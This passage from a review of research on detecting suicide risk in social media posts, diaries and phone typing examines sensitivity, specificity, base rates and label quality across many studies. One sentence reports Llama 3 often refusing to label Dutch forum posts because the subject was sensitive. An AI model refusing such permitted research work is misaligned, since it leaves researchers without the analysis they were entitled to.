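The 75 percent depends on a sample in which one person in eight was suicidal. At the base rate of 0.5 percent used for the 100,000 writers, the same sensitivity and specificity give

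$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.53}{0.005 \times 0.53 + 0.995 \times 0.03} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percent. The unrounded counts give 9.5 percent, but even that figure rests on three false positives. With two it would have been nearly 14 percent, and with six it would have been 5 percent.

The main strength of Braithwaite and colleagues' study is that its labels come from asking participants about their own suicidal thoughts. Few later studies have done this, because recruiting people one at a time produces small samples.

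### Finding the cases

A quicker method is to label each post by the forum it came from. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* uses a Reddit dataset of 231,998 posts, half from r/SuicideWatch, a forum about suicidal thoughts, and half from r/teenagers, a general forum for young people. Every post from r/SuicideWatch counts as suicidal, even if the writer is asking how to help her suicidal brother, and every post from r/teenagers counts as harmless, whatever its content.

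*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on this shortcut. Two psychologists on the team read the posting histories of 150 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch. In 84 percent of cases, the person's first post there explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis.

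The choice of harmless posts may matter more than these errors. A model can do well on the Reddit data by learning to tell a suicide forum from teenagers chatting about school. The study by Shimgekar and colleagues has a related problem, because its 500 controls had never taken part in any mental-health forum. That rule excludes people who write about being depressed, anxious or bereaved but are not suicidal, and a deployed detector would have to tell these people apart from those in danger.

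On a general platform, suicidal posts are too rare to find by reading at random. *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (2024) used about 5.3 million public posts from RallyPoint, a social network for the US military. Zuromski, Low and colleagues wrote rules to find words such as "pills", "hopeless" and "ptsd", and others to recognise harmless material such as advertisements. Software combined the rules into an estimated probability for each post. The labellers gave priority to the posts with the highest estimates and labelled 7,967 in total.

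In the final test, on 1,279 posts, the best model found 94 of 110 suicidal posts (a sensitivity of 85 percent) and wrongly flagged 52 of 1,169 others (a specificity of 96 percent). Its positive predictive value was 64 percent. The false-positive rate across all of RallyPoint is probably lower than the 4 percent measured here, because the rules selected unusually difficult harmless posts, many about depression or trauma. The rules also selected suicidal posts with some recognisable sign in them, so we can infer little from the 85 percent about posts that the rules ranked too low for anybody to read.

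Zuromski and colleagues accepted the false flags because a flagged user sees a message encouraging them to contact a crisis line, and someone who doesn't need it can scroll past. They say they would want higher precision if a flag led to a welfare check or a hospital admission.

### Deciding what a post means

The RallyPoint labellers used a codebook that lists "I want to sleep forever" as ambiguous without the rest of the post, much like the diary sentence. They counted only explicit mentions of the writer's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but included past episodes, so a veteran describing an attempt in his youth gets the same label as one describing a plan for tonight. The researchers would have preferred to label past and current episodes separately, but had too few suicidal posts to do so.

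Annotators disagree most about how serious a post is. Desmet and Hoste (2017), in *Online suicide prevention through optimised text classification*, had staff and volunteers from the Flemish suicide prevention centre label Dutch posts from Netlog, a social network popular with teenagers. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.86 for whether a post was about suicide at all, but only 0.58 for whether the post showed that its author or someone the author knew had suicidal thoughts or plans. One user wrote that some people can't cope and that suicide is their exit. Some annotators took this as a comment about people in general, others as a veiled statement about the author.

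In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (Yang, Leonard and colleagues, 2025), a computer science lecturer and four undergraduates sorted 2,499 Reddit posts into four levels of risk. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.56, about the same as the crisis workers' 0.58, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Training in suicide prevention did not remove the ambiguity, presumably because the posts lack the information needed to resolve it. The highest level is for posts that mention a past attempt, so someone who has been well for ten years since an attempt can rank above someone with a current plan.

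Human disagreement also limits what a model's score can mean. When one crisis worker's severity labels served as the answer key for another's, the average F1 score was only 62 percent. F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is high only when both are high. Desmet and Hoste treat agreement between annotators as a rough upper limit on the performance of any classifier trained on their labels.

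### Training on one mixture and using another

Older classifiers, like the one Braithwaite and colleagues used, count words. Zuromski and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with two sentences, one about giving up because a test is too hard and the other about giving up because life is too hard. A program that only weighs word frequencies can hardly distinguish them. Newer models such as BERT and its variant RoBERTa first learn general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in large collections of text. Researchers then train them further on labelled posts. On RallyPoint, a simple word-frequency model found 44 percent of suicidal posts and RoBERTa found 73 percent. Adding information about the post and its author, such as topic tags and the author's standing on the site, raised this to 85 percent.

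Whichever model they use, researchers tend to train it on a mixture with far more suicidal posts than it will meet in use. This distorts its scores, as with the half-and-half sample of 100,000 texts, and the distortion has a general correction. Let *s* be the model's score, π₀ the share of true cases in the training sample, and π the true base rate. The corrected probability *q* follows from

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

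The corrected odds are the model's odds divided by the sample's prior odds and multiplied by the true prior odds. The division removes the sample's base rate, leaving only the evidence in the text, and the multiplication applies the true base rate.

In a sample where half the writers are true cases, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.5 percent of writers are true cases, the prior odds are 1 to 199, so the corrected odds are 9 to 199, a probability of about 4 percent. A flagged writer would be more likely than not to be a true case only if the original score were above 0.995.

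π₀ should be the proportion of suicidal examples that the model effectively learned from, which may differ from the proportion in the data the researchers collected. On a Dutch forum for adolescents, Blum and colleagues identified 284 users who went on to write a suicidal post and 7,256 who did not. They discarded users in the larger group from the training data until the two groups were equal. A score of 0.90 from a model trained this way would mean about a 26 percent chance that a user on that forum would go on to write a suicidal post. Zuromski and colleagues instead made errors on suicidal posts count for more during training, which works much like adding copies of those posts. In both studies, using the proportion in the raw data as π₀ would leave the corrected probabilities too high.

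Blum and colleagues chose the 50–50 mixture mainly by its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on the base rate. This may explain why their choice seems to contradict the hospital study by Kitchen and colleagues, where training on the full population gave much better precision. A platform worried about false alarms might choose a different mixture.

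### Tests at realistic rates

Desmet and Hoste tested their classifier on 10,040 Netlog posts, of which 58, or 0.58 percent, were about suicide. It flagged 37 posts, 36 of them correctly, so it raised only one false alarm. Because almost all the posts were about other things, a classifier with 95 percent specificity would have raised about 500.

The first classifier looked for posts about suicide, which usually contain words that few other posts contain. A classifier for such a topic can have extremely high specificity, so it can keep false alarms low even when relevant posts are rare. This one raised very few false alarms in 300,040 posts, but its recall fell to 62 percent, from above 90 percent in earlier tests on data with a higher proportion of posts about suicide. Desmet and Hoste found that the missed posts they examined did not explicitly mention suicide. A second classifier, for posts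 showing suicidal thoughts or plans, found only 11 of 26.

Blum and colleagues tried to predict a suicidal post before the user had written it, which is much harder. Their data came from the forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch helpline for people aged 12 to 18, so most of these writers were at least looking for some kind of support. The model, EARLY-SIB, processes up to 30 of a user's earlier posts and replies in order, along with titles and tags. In their made-up example, the interactions that count most towards a flag are a complaint that school is too much and a reply to someone who wanted tips against self-harm.

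The model was tested on data with the forum's natural rate of suicidal posting. It found 71 percent of the users who later wrote a suicidal post, and 10 percent of its flags were correct. Its balanced accuracy of 73 percent implies a specificity of about 75 percent. It flagged 200 of the 284 adolescents who later wrote a suicidal post, along with roughly 1,800 who did not. The likelihood ratio is 2.8, almost the same as the 2.7 that Pokorny achieved in 1983 by rating veterans by hand, although the two predicted very different outcomes.

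Some of the 284 may not be true cases. Blum and colleagues labelled about 700 suicide-tagged posts by hand, trained a language model on these and on 1,300 ordinary posts, and used it to label the whole forum. The model's precision was 92 percent on data in which 28 percent of posts were suicidal. Suicidal posts are scarcer on the whole forum, so the base-rate problem affects the labels as well as the predictions, and a larger share of the positive labels is likely to be wrong.

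The timing of the signals also makes prevention difficult. For most users, the most predictive interaction came within ten days of the suicidal post, and for 23 percent it came less than a day before. A moderator who reviews flags once a week would often see one only after the user had posted.

### Implicit risk and the company people keep

Shimgekar and colleagues also tried to predict a disclosure, in this case a person's first post on r/SuicideWatch. They gave the model only what each of the 500 people who made such a post had written elsewhere on Reddit beforehand, about ten posts on average. Of the 150 histories psychologists read, 87 percent had no explicit suicidal content, and the rest had only vague expressions of distress.

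The researchers also tested whether other people's writing would help the model. They tried replies to the user and, separately, posts by the user's "top neighbours", the ten most prominent people in the network of users who comment on one another. The table shows how the model performed with each combination.

| Text given to the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own posts | 84% | 85% | 84% |
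| Own posts and comments | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| Own posts and comments, plus replies from others | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| Top neighbours' posts only | 92% | 74% | 82% |
| Own posts and top neighbours' posts | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Everything | 75% | 56% | 64% |

Including replies from peers made the predictions worse, possibly because sympathy and advice obscure the user's own signals. Posts by top neighbours improved the predictions, and the model did almost as well from those posts alone as from the user's own.

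Shimgekar and colleagues take this as evidence that suicidal thinking is partly a social process. The cases' neighbours wrote more about mental health, anxiety and death than the cases themselves, while the controls' neighbours showed no such difference. But this contrast may partly reflect how the researchers selected the two groups. They chose controls who avoided mental-health forums, and such people probably have fewer contacts who use them. A comparison with people who use a depression forum but never post on r/SuicideWatch would help to settle the question.

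Comments were also unhelpful in this study, but that finding does not apply to the military forum. There, 91 percent of suicidal posts were comments on something another user had written, so a detector that skipped comments would have missed them. Only 4 percent were status updates.

The best version has 90 percent precision and recall on groups of equal size, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, about 4 percent of its flags would be correct. A platform would also have to analyse the writing of ten other people for every user it assesses. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can infer risk in people who have deliberately kept it to themselves, and warn that users who know this may change what they write or stop writing.

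### A test without harmless posts

Real implicit posts are hard to collect because it is difficult to be sure that they are suicidal. Li and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to write DeepSuiMind, a set of 1,605 posts that express suicidal thoughts indirectly, based on frameworks from cognitive psychology. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* uses this dataset to test detection of implicit ideation and reports an F1 score of 99.7 percent.

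The system in that paper has a sensible two-stage design. A BERT classifier, which takes little compute, classifies short posts when it is confident, which covers roughly two-thirds of the Reddit test posts. Longer or doubtful posts go to a second stage, which has two versions. In one, a large language model assesses the post under three different instructions (cautious, sceptical and balanced), and the system takes a vote of the three verdicts, using BERT's to break ties. In the other, a language model fills in a short form recording suicidal intent, level of distress, any plan, metaphor and hints of farewell, and simpler classifiers combine the answers with BERT's verdict.

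The test cannot measure false alarms because DeepSuiMind contains no harmless posts. Precision is therefore always 100 percent, and F1 reduces to 2 × recall / (1 + recall), which depends only on recall. A program that labels every post suicidal would score 100 percent, higher than every system in the paper.

The paper's results nearly demonstrate this. One instruction told GPT-5, a 2025 language model, to answer "suicide" whenever in doubt. The table compares GPT-5 under this instruction with other systems. The table's false-positive rates are calculated from the recall and F1 the paper reports for its Reddit test set, where half the posts are harmless.

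| System | Recall, DeepSuiMind | Recall, Reddit | False-positive rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, flag if in doubt | 99.0% | 99.98% | 82% |
| GPT-5, balanced instruction | 51.7% | 84.8% | 14% |
| BERT alone | 88.5% | 96.7% | 1.9% |
| Two-stage, simpler classifiers | 99.4% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Two-stage, language-model vote | 99.9% | 98.7% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 with the cautious instruction had an F1 of 99.5 percent on DeepSuiMind, within a fraction of a point of the two-stage system, but it also flagged about four in five ordinary posts. The two-stage system is clearly better because it keeps false alarms low on Reddit. However, those false alarms were measured on posts from r/teenagers. For implicit risk, the most important error is flagging a harmless post that uses the same dark metaphors as DeepSuiMind, and nobody has shown how often the two-stage system would do this.

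The extra sensitivity from the language-model vote can also make a larger share of flags wrong. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, about 21 percent of BERT's flags would be correct, compared with 12 percent for the two-stage system with the vote. The two-stage system's false-positive rate is only 1.7 percentage points higher, but this adds many false flags relative to correct ones because almost everyone screened has no suicidal thoughts.

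Besides lacking harmless cases, synthetic posts have no human author, so nobody can ask what the writer meant or find out what happened afterwards. DeepSuiMind's posts came from a language model instructed to express suicidal thoughts, which removes the uncertainty that makes real implicit posts difficult. They are also easier to read than the Reddit posts and longer, averaging 420 tokens (words or parts of words) against 168. Real posts have misspellings, private jokes and half-finished thoughts, and many are only a line long. A language model's prose may also be easier for another language model to interpret than a teenager's.

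Zuromski and colleagues wrote 482 artificial posts, about half of them harmless, to enlarge their training set, and used none of them in the final test. Blum and colleagues collected 138 real posts that users had tagged with suicide but that didn't express the users' own suicidal thoughts, which is closer to the test that implicit detection needs. On these harder posts, their labelling model's F1 score fell from 96 to 88 percent.

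### Do the labels track later behaviour?

A post on r/SuicideWatch discloses suicidal thoughts, but researchers who want to predict attempts need to know who has attempted suicide. In 2018, a team collected posts from 418 people who had attempted suicide in a known month. Some had donated their social media accounts, and others had written publicly about when they made the attempt. The team matched each of them with a person of the same gender and similar age who had made no known attempt, and used only posts from the six months before the attempt.

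At a 10 percent false-positive rate, the models identified 70 to 85 percent of the people who would attempt suicide. The researchers assumed that 6 percent of the people screened would make an attempt. Under that assumption, about 35 percent of flags would be correct if the models identified 85 percent of attempts. If only 0.5 percent of the people screened would make an attempt, about 4 percent of flags would be correct. Blum and colleagues add that posts from people with a history of attempts may already mention suicide openly, which makes the task easier than early detection.

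Posts from three to six months before the attempt were about as useful to the models as posts from the last weeks. The models had apparently learned to identify people who are vulnerable over long periods, but not to detect when a crisis was near. They might help a clinic decide whom to invite for an assessment, but not help a platform decide whether to call an ambulance.

*A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* (Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues, 2020) found something similar with tweets. Its system scores each tweet for stress, loneliness, hopelessness and other states, and predicts whether the user will later tweet about suicidal thoughts. The AUC was 0.88, and it stayed at 0.75 or above even when the tweets were up to four months old. The scores also gave some information about timing. When a user's score rose above their usual range, the odds of a suicidal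 tweet in the next ten days were about seven times higher.

Average scores in US counties were also associated with suicide death rates, most strongly for younger people. This is some evidence that the scores relate to real deaths. It does not show that the people with high scores were the ones who died, because a county with high unemployment, for example, could have both gloomier tweets and more suicides.

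The next table compares the studies at a common base rate of 0.5 percent. The last column is the share of flags that would be correct.

| Study | What a "true case" is | Likelihood ratio | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite and colleagues | Questionnaire score above the cutoff | 21 | 9.5% |
| Desmet and Hoste | Post is about suicide | about 6,000 | 97% |
| Roy and colleagues | Later tweet about suicidal thoughts | 3.8 | 1.9% |
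| Zuromski and colleagues | Post mentions own suicidal thoughts or acts, past or present | 19 | 9% |
| Blum and colleagues | Later post that a model labels suicidal | 2.8 | 1.4% |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Later first post on r/SuicideWatch | 9 | 4% |

The likelihood ratio falls sharply as the target moves from the content of the post to the person's later behavior. None of the six targets is a suicide attempt or a death. Given its 97 percent figure, the Netlog classifier would be an excellent tool for finding posts about suicide, but a company using it would still have to work out which authors were in danger.

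### Other platforms, languages and groups

All of these teams tested their models on posts from the sites where they had trained them, apart from the synthetic posts in DeepSuiMind. This is easier than testing on posts from an unfamiliar site. Zuromski and colleagues found that RallyPoint users write about veterans, traumatic brain injury and Iwo Jima far more than English speakers in general, and they caution that their model may not work where people write differently. Their codebook for labellers includes military phrases such as "one of the 22 a day", which people use when they fear becoming part of a widely quoted figure for suicides among veterans.

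Language also changes over time on a single site. When Roy and colleagues trained a model only on tweets from before August 2018 and tested it on later ones, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The drop is modest, but the training and test tweets were less than a year apart.

The same system worked about equally well for men and women, but its accuracy fell steadily as users' ages rose from about 20 to 45. Roy and colleagues had to estimate those ages with another algorithm, so the exact pattern with age is uncertain. Most of the people in the 2018 study of attempts were women aged 18 to 24, while most of the people who wrote the RallyPoint posts were men, many of them over 55. A platform open to everyone would have to apply such a model to groups it had barely been tested on.

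For languages other than English, a model's instructions can affect its results as much as the posts do. Blum and colleagues asked Llama 3, a small language model from 2024, to identify suicidal posts on the Dutch forum before any training on the task. It found about a third of them with English instructions but 2 percent with Dutch instructions, partly because it often refused to answer on such a sensitive subject. Training on labelled Dutch posts raised this to 84 percent with the simpler of two Dutch instructions. Other languages would need their own labelled posts, but Desmet and Hoste point out that privacy and consent limit what suicide prevention centres can share.

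## Diaries and private messages

People who post on Reddit or Twitter know that strangers may read what they write. A diary has no such audience, and a private message usually has one reader, so the writing may be more honest. It is also much harder to get, because researchers need the writer's consent unless the writer was a famous person who has died.

### Virginia Woolf's last sixty days

The novelist Virginia Woolf, who made at least three suicide attempts, killed herself on 28 March 1941. In *Potential use of text classification tools as signatures of suicidal behavior*, De Ávila Berni, Rabelo-da-Ponte and colleagues (2018) tested whether a program could distinguish 46 letters and diary entries she wrote in the 60 days before her death from 54 she wrote in other periods.

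They used a naive Bayes classifier, a common method for filtering spam. It ignores word order and grammar. For each word that occurs in at least five texts, it learns how often the word turns up in texts from the final period and how often in the others. It then combines the evidence from all the words in a new text:

$$\frac{P(\text{final}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{final})}{P(\text{other})} \times \prod_j \frac{P(w_j\mid\text{final})}{P(w_j\mid\text{other})}$$

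Here *w<sub>j</sub>* records whether word *j* is present. This is Bayes' rule again, with one likelihood ratio for each word. The method is called "naive" because it wrongly treats words as independent.

The program's sensitivity was 69 percent and its specificity 92 percent. Those percentages fit a test set of only 25 texts, in which the program recognised 9 of the 13 from the final period and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 12. With just 13 texts from the final period, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 39 to 91 percent.

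It is also doubtful that the program had learned anything about suicide. When the researchers removed the words "and", "one", "but" and "the", specificity fell to 25 percent. The new figures are consistent with a different sample of 25 texts, only eight of them from other periods, so some of the fall may be due to chance. But short texts are more likely to lack such words, so the program may partly have been sorting texts by length. Among the more frequent words, "war" stood out only in the final period. De Ávila Berni and colleagues suggest a link with Woolf's depression, but a simpler explanation is that Britain was at war in early 1941. "Never" and "nothing" were more frequent in the texts from other periods.

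The study shows that Woolf's word use in her last two months differed from that in a sample of her other texts, but it can't show why. The researchers acknowledge that the difference might reflect one depressive episode, or something unrelated to her mental state, and that she may not have been well when she wrote the comparison texts. They also counted the 60 days back from her death, which her doctor could not have done in January 1941. A harder test would be to train the program on one crisis and see whether it flagged the weeks before another, but not the times when she was depressed and made no attempt.

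Choosing groups of similar size also makes the result look better than it is. *The Diary of Virginia Woolf*, which *Linguistic Features and Psychological States* analyses in full, has 1,577 entries. At the same error rates, the program would wrongly flag about 130 of them and correctly flag at most 32, even if all 46 of the final texts were diary entries. So even for a writer who died by suicide, at most one flag in five would be right.

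### Comparing people with themselves

The Woolf study does have one advantage over most work on social media, which is that it compares a writer with herself. A detector that compares people with each other will keep flagging the novelist whose work is always bleak. The within-person approach instead splits any measure *x*, such as the share of angry words that person *i* writes on day *t*, into two parts:

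$$x_{it} = \bar{x}_i + (x_{it} - \bar{x}_i)$$

The first part is the person's usual level, and the second is how far that day differs from it. The bleak novelist has a high usual level but differs from it only when something changes.

*Novel Methods to Predict Suicide Attempts by Young Adults using Personal Communication* (Nobles, Glenn and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team collected data that would allow such comparisons. They combined a clinical interview about each person's mental health history with text messages, call records, emails and social media. The same team then studied 189,478 text messages from 33 people who had attempted suicide, in *Can Text Messages Identify Suicide Risk in Real Time?* (Glenn, Nobles and colleagues, 2020). The participants identified when they had attempted suicide and when their risk was lower, such as times when they had suicidal thoughts but made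 no attempt. Software scored the messages for self-focus, sentiment and social engagement.

On average, messages from the two weeks before an attempt were no different from those in the other periods, but anger rose and positive emotion fell more steeply as an attempt approached. This comparison is demanding because it sets an attempt against suicidal thoughts in the same person. However, a difference in average slopes doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of an alarm for rising anger, so a clinic can't work out from it how many of the attempts the alarm would have caught, or how often it would go off during an ordinary quarrel. The study also included only people who had survived their attempts, and they had to date the attempts from memory.

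For *In their own words*, Treves, Bloom and colleagues (2026) recorded what teenagers typed on their phones as they typed it, so the study did not rely on memory. Of 223 adolescents in the six-month study, five had typing data from the month before they went into hospital in a suicidal crisis. In four of the five, both suicide-related language and negative sentiment rose above the teenager's own average in the last ten days before admission. One girl's suicide-related language reached eleven times her usual rate the day before.

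Both signals also rose at times when no crisis followed. The software also had trouble with context because it read one entry at a time. If a teenager types "I went to school" and then "I hated it", neither entry alone shows that school is the problem. Two clinicians who read the same ten days of entries found conflicts with family and friends that the software had largely missed. One of the four teenagers whose signals rose had joined the study only ten days before going into hospital, so there was no earlier period for comparison. Any system that compares people with their own past has this weakness with new users.

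Comparing people with themselves does not remove the base-rate problem either. Following 223 teenagers for six months gives about 40,000 person-days, of which only 50 fall within the ten days before one of these five admissions. A daily alarm with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would go off on 40 of those 50 days and on about 2,000 others, so 2 percent of alarms would be correct, even though the researchers had recruited these teenagers for their high risk.

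The main advantage of typing data is that it is available more often than survey answers. In the month before admission, it was available on 96 percent of days, while the teenagers answered the study's survey questions on only 33 percent. *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing* (Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that people are less likely to answer such surveys during a suicidal crisis, when the answers matter most.

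### Language models as diary readers

Language models can process whole sentences, so they should analyse diaries better than programs that count words such as "the". Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 428 entries by 91 users of Mind Station, an app for writing about the day's events and emotions. They labelled 73 of the entries as depressive.

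GPT-4 found all of the depressive entries, but it also flagged 35 percent of the others (a specificity of 65 percent), and only 38 percent of its flags were correct. If its false flags were spread evenly, a person who was not depressed and wrote every day would get about ten a month. A version of GPT-3.5 that was fine-tuned on the diaries and told to reason step by step had a specificity of 96 percent but missed more than a third of the depressive entries.

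A questionnaire score normally determined whether an entry was labeled depressive. When there was no score, a psychiatrist labeled the entry by looking for statements such as "I want to die" or "I am depressed". For those entries, a correct answer shows only that the model's label matched the psychiatrist's reading of the same text. The diaries were also not fully private, since a clinician replied to the entries and users had signed up partly for those replies.

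Studies of suicidal thoughts have mostly used writing that someone asked for. An early study, *Novel Use of Natural Language Processing (NLP) to Predict Suicidal Ideation* (Cook, Progovac and colleagues, 2016), analysed the answers that people in Madrid gave to "how do you feel today?" after leaving psychiatric care. Sensitivity was 56 percent and specificity 57 percent, which is close to guessing. The positive predictive value of 61 percent looks better only because about 55 percent of the cases in the test had suicidal thoughts, as these figures imply. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) had 1,064 psychiatric patients finish incomplete sentences. Newer models picked out patients at high risk of suicide with an AUC above 0.7, and did best on sentences about the self.

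Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, used text closer to what people write in a journaling app, but the entries were synthetic. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote them in response to prompts from the app of NeuroFlow, a digital health company some of whose staff were on the research team. Five clinicians rated 125 of the entries for suicide risk. Measured against the clinicians' consensus on whether to intervene, a vote of five OpenAI models had 94 percent sensitivity and 91 percent specificity.

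The clinicians thought that 40 percent of the entries called for intervention. If only 0.5 percent had, the same accuracy would have made only about 5 percent of flags correct. The clinicians agreed perfectly on the 21 entries they felt surest about, but on the 42 they felt least sure about, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.12), so there was hardly a right answer to compare the models' answers with. GPT-4o mini was one of the five voters, so it was judging text it had written.

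MindfulDiary, which Taewan Kim and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to ask psychiatric patients about their day and help them turn the answers into a diary entry, which their psychiatrist can read. The designers divided the conversation into stages with separate instructions and reserved one stage for sensitive topics such as self-harm and suicide, so a risky entry changes how the app responds. In a four-week trial, 28 patients with major depression and five psychiatrists used the app. The trial examined whether the app helped them and did not set out to measure how many risky entries it recognised.

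### What teenagers type on their phones

The best evidence on private writing at a realistic base rate comes from Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*. They collected more than six million entries, including messages, web searches and notes, from 465 teenagers. For the main test, trained staff labelled 171,468 entries by 22 of the teenagers and found that 749 (0.44 percent) were related to suicide.

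The researchers built a list of words, phrases and emojis that includes teenage slang such as "kms" for "kill myself". The list found 86 percent of the suicide-related entries, and 57 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini also found 86 percent, but only 36 percent of its flags were correct. The model had seen only a few examples, while the researchers had refined the list on similar data. They expect that further training would improve a language model's results.

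The next table shows these results alongside the others. The specificities for Bloom and colleagues and the share of correct flags for Holley and colleagues are calculated from the published figures.

| Study | What a "true case" is | Share of test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Ávila Berni and colleagues | Text from Woolf's last 60 days | 52% | 69% | 92% | 90% |
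| Cook and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts after discharge | about 55% | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| Shin and colleagues, GPT-4 | Entry labelled depressive | 17% | 100% | 65% | 38% |
| Holley and colleagues, five models | Clinicians would intervene | 40% | 94% | 91% | 87% |
| Bloom and colleagues, word list | Entry related to suicide | 0.44% | 86% | 99.7% | 57% |
| Bloom and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Entry related to suicide | 0.44% | 86% | 99.3% | 36% |

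The word list does well because, like the Netlog classifier, it looks for a topic, but its performance fell in a younger, lower-risk group, where only 34 of 54,221 entries were related to suicide. A cruder keyword system in *HealthySMS Text Messaging System Adjunct to Adolescent Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* did far worse. It flagged 76 of 1,002 texts from teenagers in a therapy programme, and only two of the 76 contained real signs of risk.

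Bloom and colleagues then had staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one of their two main groups. Just over half were about suicide. Of those, an estimated 20 percent were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5 percent seriously expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Roughly one flagged entry in 13 was therefore the kind of statement a parent would imagine if told that their child had been flagged. The rest of the entries about suicide included song lyrics, gossip about celebrities, insults and attempts to comfort a friend. GPT-4o mini was poor at identifying the serious statements. It found 65 percent of them, but two-thirds of the entries it chose were something else, and it did not reliably distinguish "missed the bus kms" (kill myself) from "thinking about kms".

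### Candour and letting off steam

One view of dark private writing is that people are franker in private, so a diary reveals danger that an interview would miss. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 46.3 percent of people with suicidal thoughts had disclosed them, so more than half had not. The opposing view is that people exaggerate, rehearse and vent when they write privately, which makes a dark entry weaker evidence of danger than the same words said to a doctor.

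The teenagers' entries give each view some support. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had only about a third higher odds of writing an entry that the word list flagged than those without one. Their odds of writing an entry that staff judged to be serious, current and about their own active suicidal thoughts or behaviour were more than three times as high. Jokes and exaggeration were about equally common in both groups, although the estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate difference. Frank statements therefore seem to be informative, but they are mixed with many others that are much less so, and software is bad at telling them apart. These results also concern past suicidal thoughts or behaviour, not future attempts. Bloom and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict danger in the short term.

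Ammerman and colleagues looked at shorter periods. For 28 days, they took a screenshot every five seconds while 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour were using their phones, and asked them about suicidal thoughts six times a day. They then searched the screenshots for words from a list developed for a crisis line. When words about suicidal thoughts appeared more often than usual for that person, the person was more likely to report planning suicide. When words about suicide methods appeared more often than usual, the person was more likely to report no active suicidal thoughts.

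That second result is weak evidence that writing about methods brings relief, because many of the matches probably had nothing to do with suicide. The method list includes "bridge", and at least one method word appeared in 46 percent of all ten-minute windows of phone use. Screenshots also capture what other people wrote. The result is, however, good evidence against using a crisis line's word list on ordinary phones.

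Research on journaling gives reason to think that dark entries can be harmless or even useful. *Monitoring students' well-being through journal analysis*, a plan for a study of students' journals, cites evidence that journaling can reduce anxiety and depression, though the effect depends on the kind of journaling, how long it lasts and who does it. The evidence on venting is more mixed. Ammerman and colleagues cite some work that links it to higher suicide risk, and other work in which talking to friends, professionals or a crisis line reduced suicidal urges that day. We can't tell from an average benefit whether a particular journal entry is relief or a warning, but the benefit means that a system that discourages people from writing could do harm.

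Whether monitoring discourages disclosure is harder to establish. Bloom and colleagues warn that teenagers who know about monitoring may disclose less or move to other apps, and they describe coded spellings, such as "sewerslide", used to avoid detection. These spellings show that teenagers adapt their language, but researchers cannot tell from them how much teenagers leave out. The living participants in these studies had agreed to let researchers use their writing, so even the most private entries came from people who had reason to know that someone might read them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare what the same people write with and without monitoring, but they cannot see the unmonitored writing. They could still count how much people write before and after monitoring begins, or ask them afterwards, in confidence, what they left out.

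## Recorded and dictated speech

Some people record or dictate their diaries, notes and drafts. A recording includes the voice as well as the words, but most detectors need text, so software has to transcribe the recording first. The software sometimes gets words wrong or adds sentences that nobody spoke.

Most studies of recorded speech use answers to a researcher's questions. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies of voice and suicide risk. The studies had a median of 67 participants, from groups such as hospital patients, veterans and callers to helplines. Fewer studies use free recordings made at home, the spoken equivalent of a diary. One thesis, *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023), has a chapter on the automated analysis of psychiatric patients' daily audio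 diaries. In the study plan *Bridging acute and chronic stress effects on inflammation*, participants describe the day's highs and lows for two minutes each evening, but the research is about stress.

The evidence on dictated letters, reports and chapters is indirect and comes from tests of transcription software and studies of other kinds of speech. The review by Marie and colleagues excluded studies that analysed only the words, so it can't show whether anyone has tested a detector on dictated documents.

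### The words and the voice

A detector can use both what a person says and how they say it. Measurements of the sound, called acoustic features, include pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate; jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the timing and strength of those vibrations; and energy, which corresponds roughly to loudness. Software can also measure pauses, speaking rate and breathiness.

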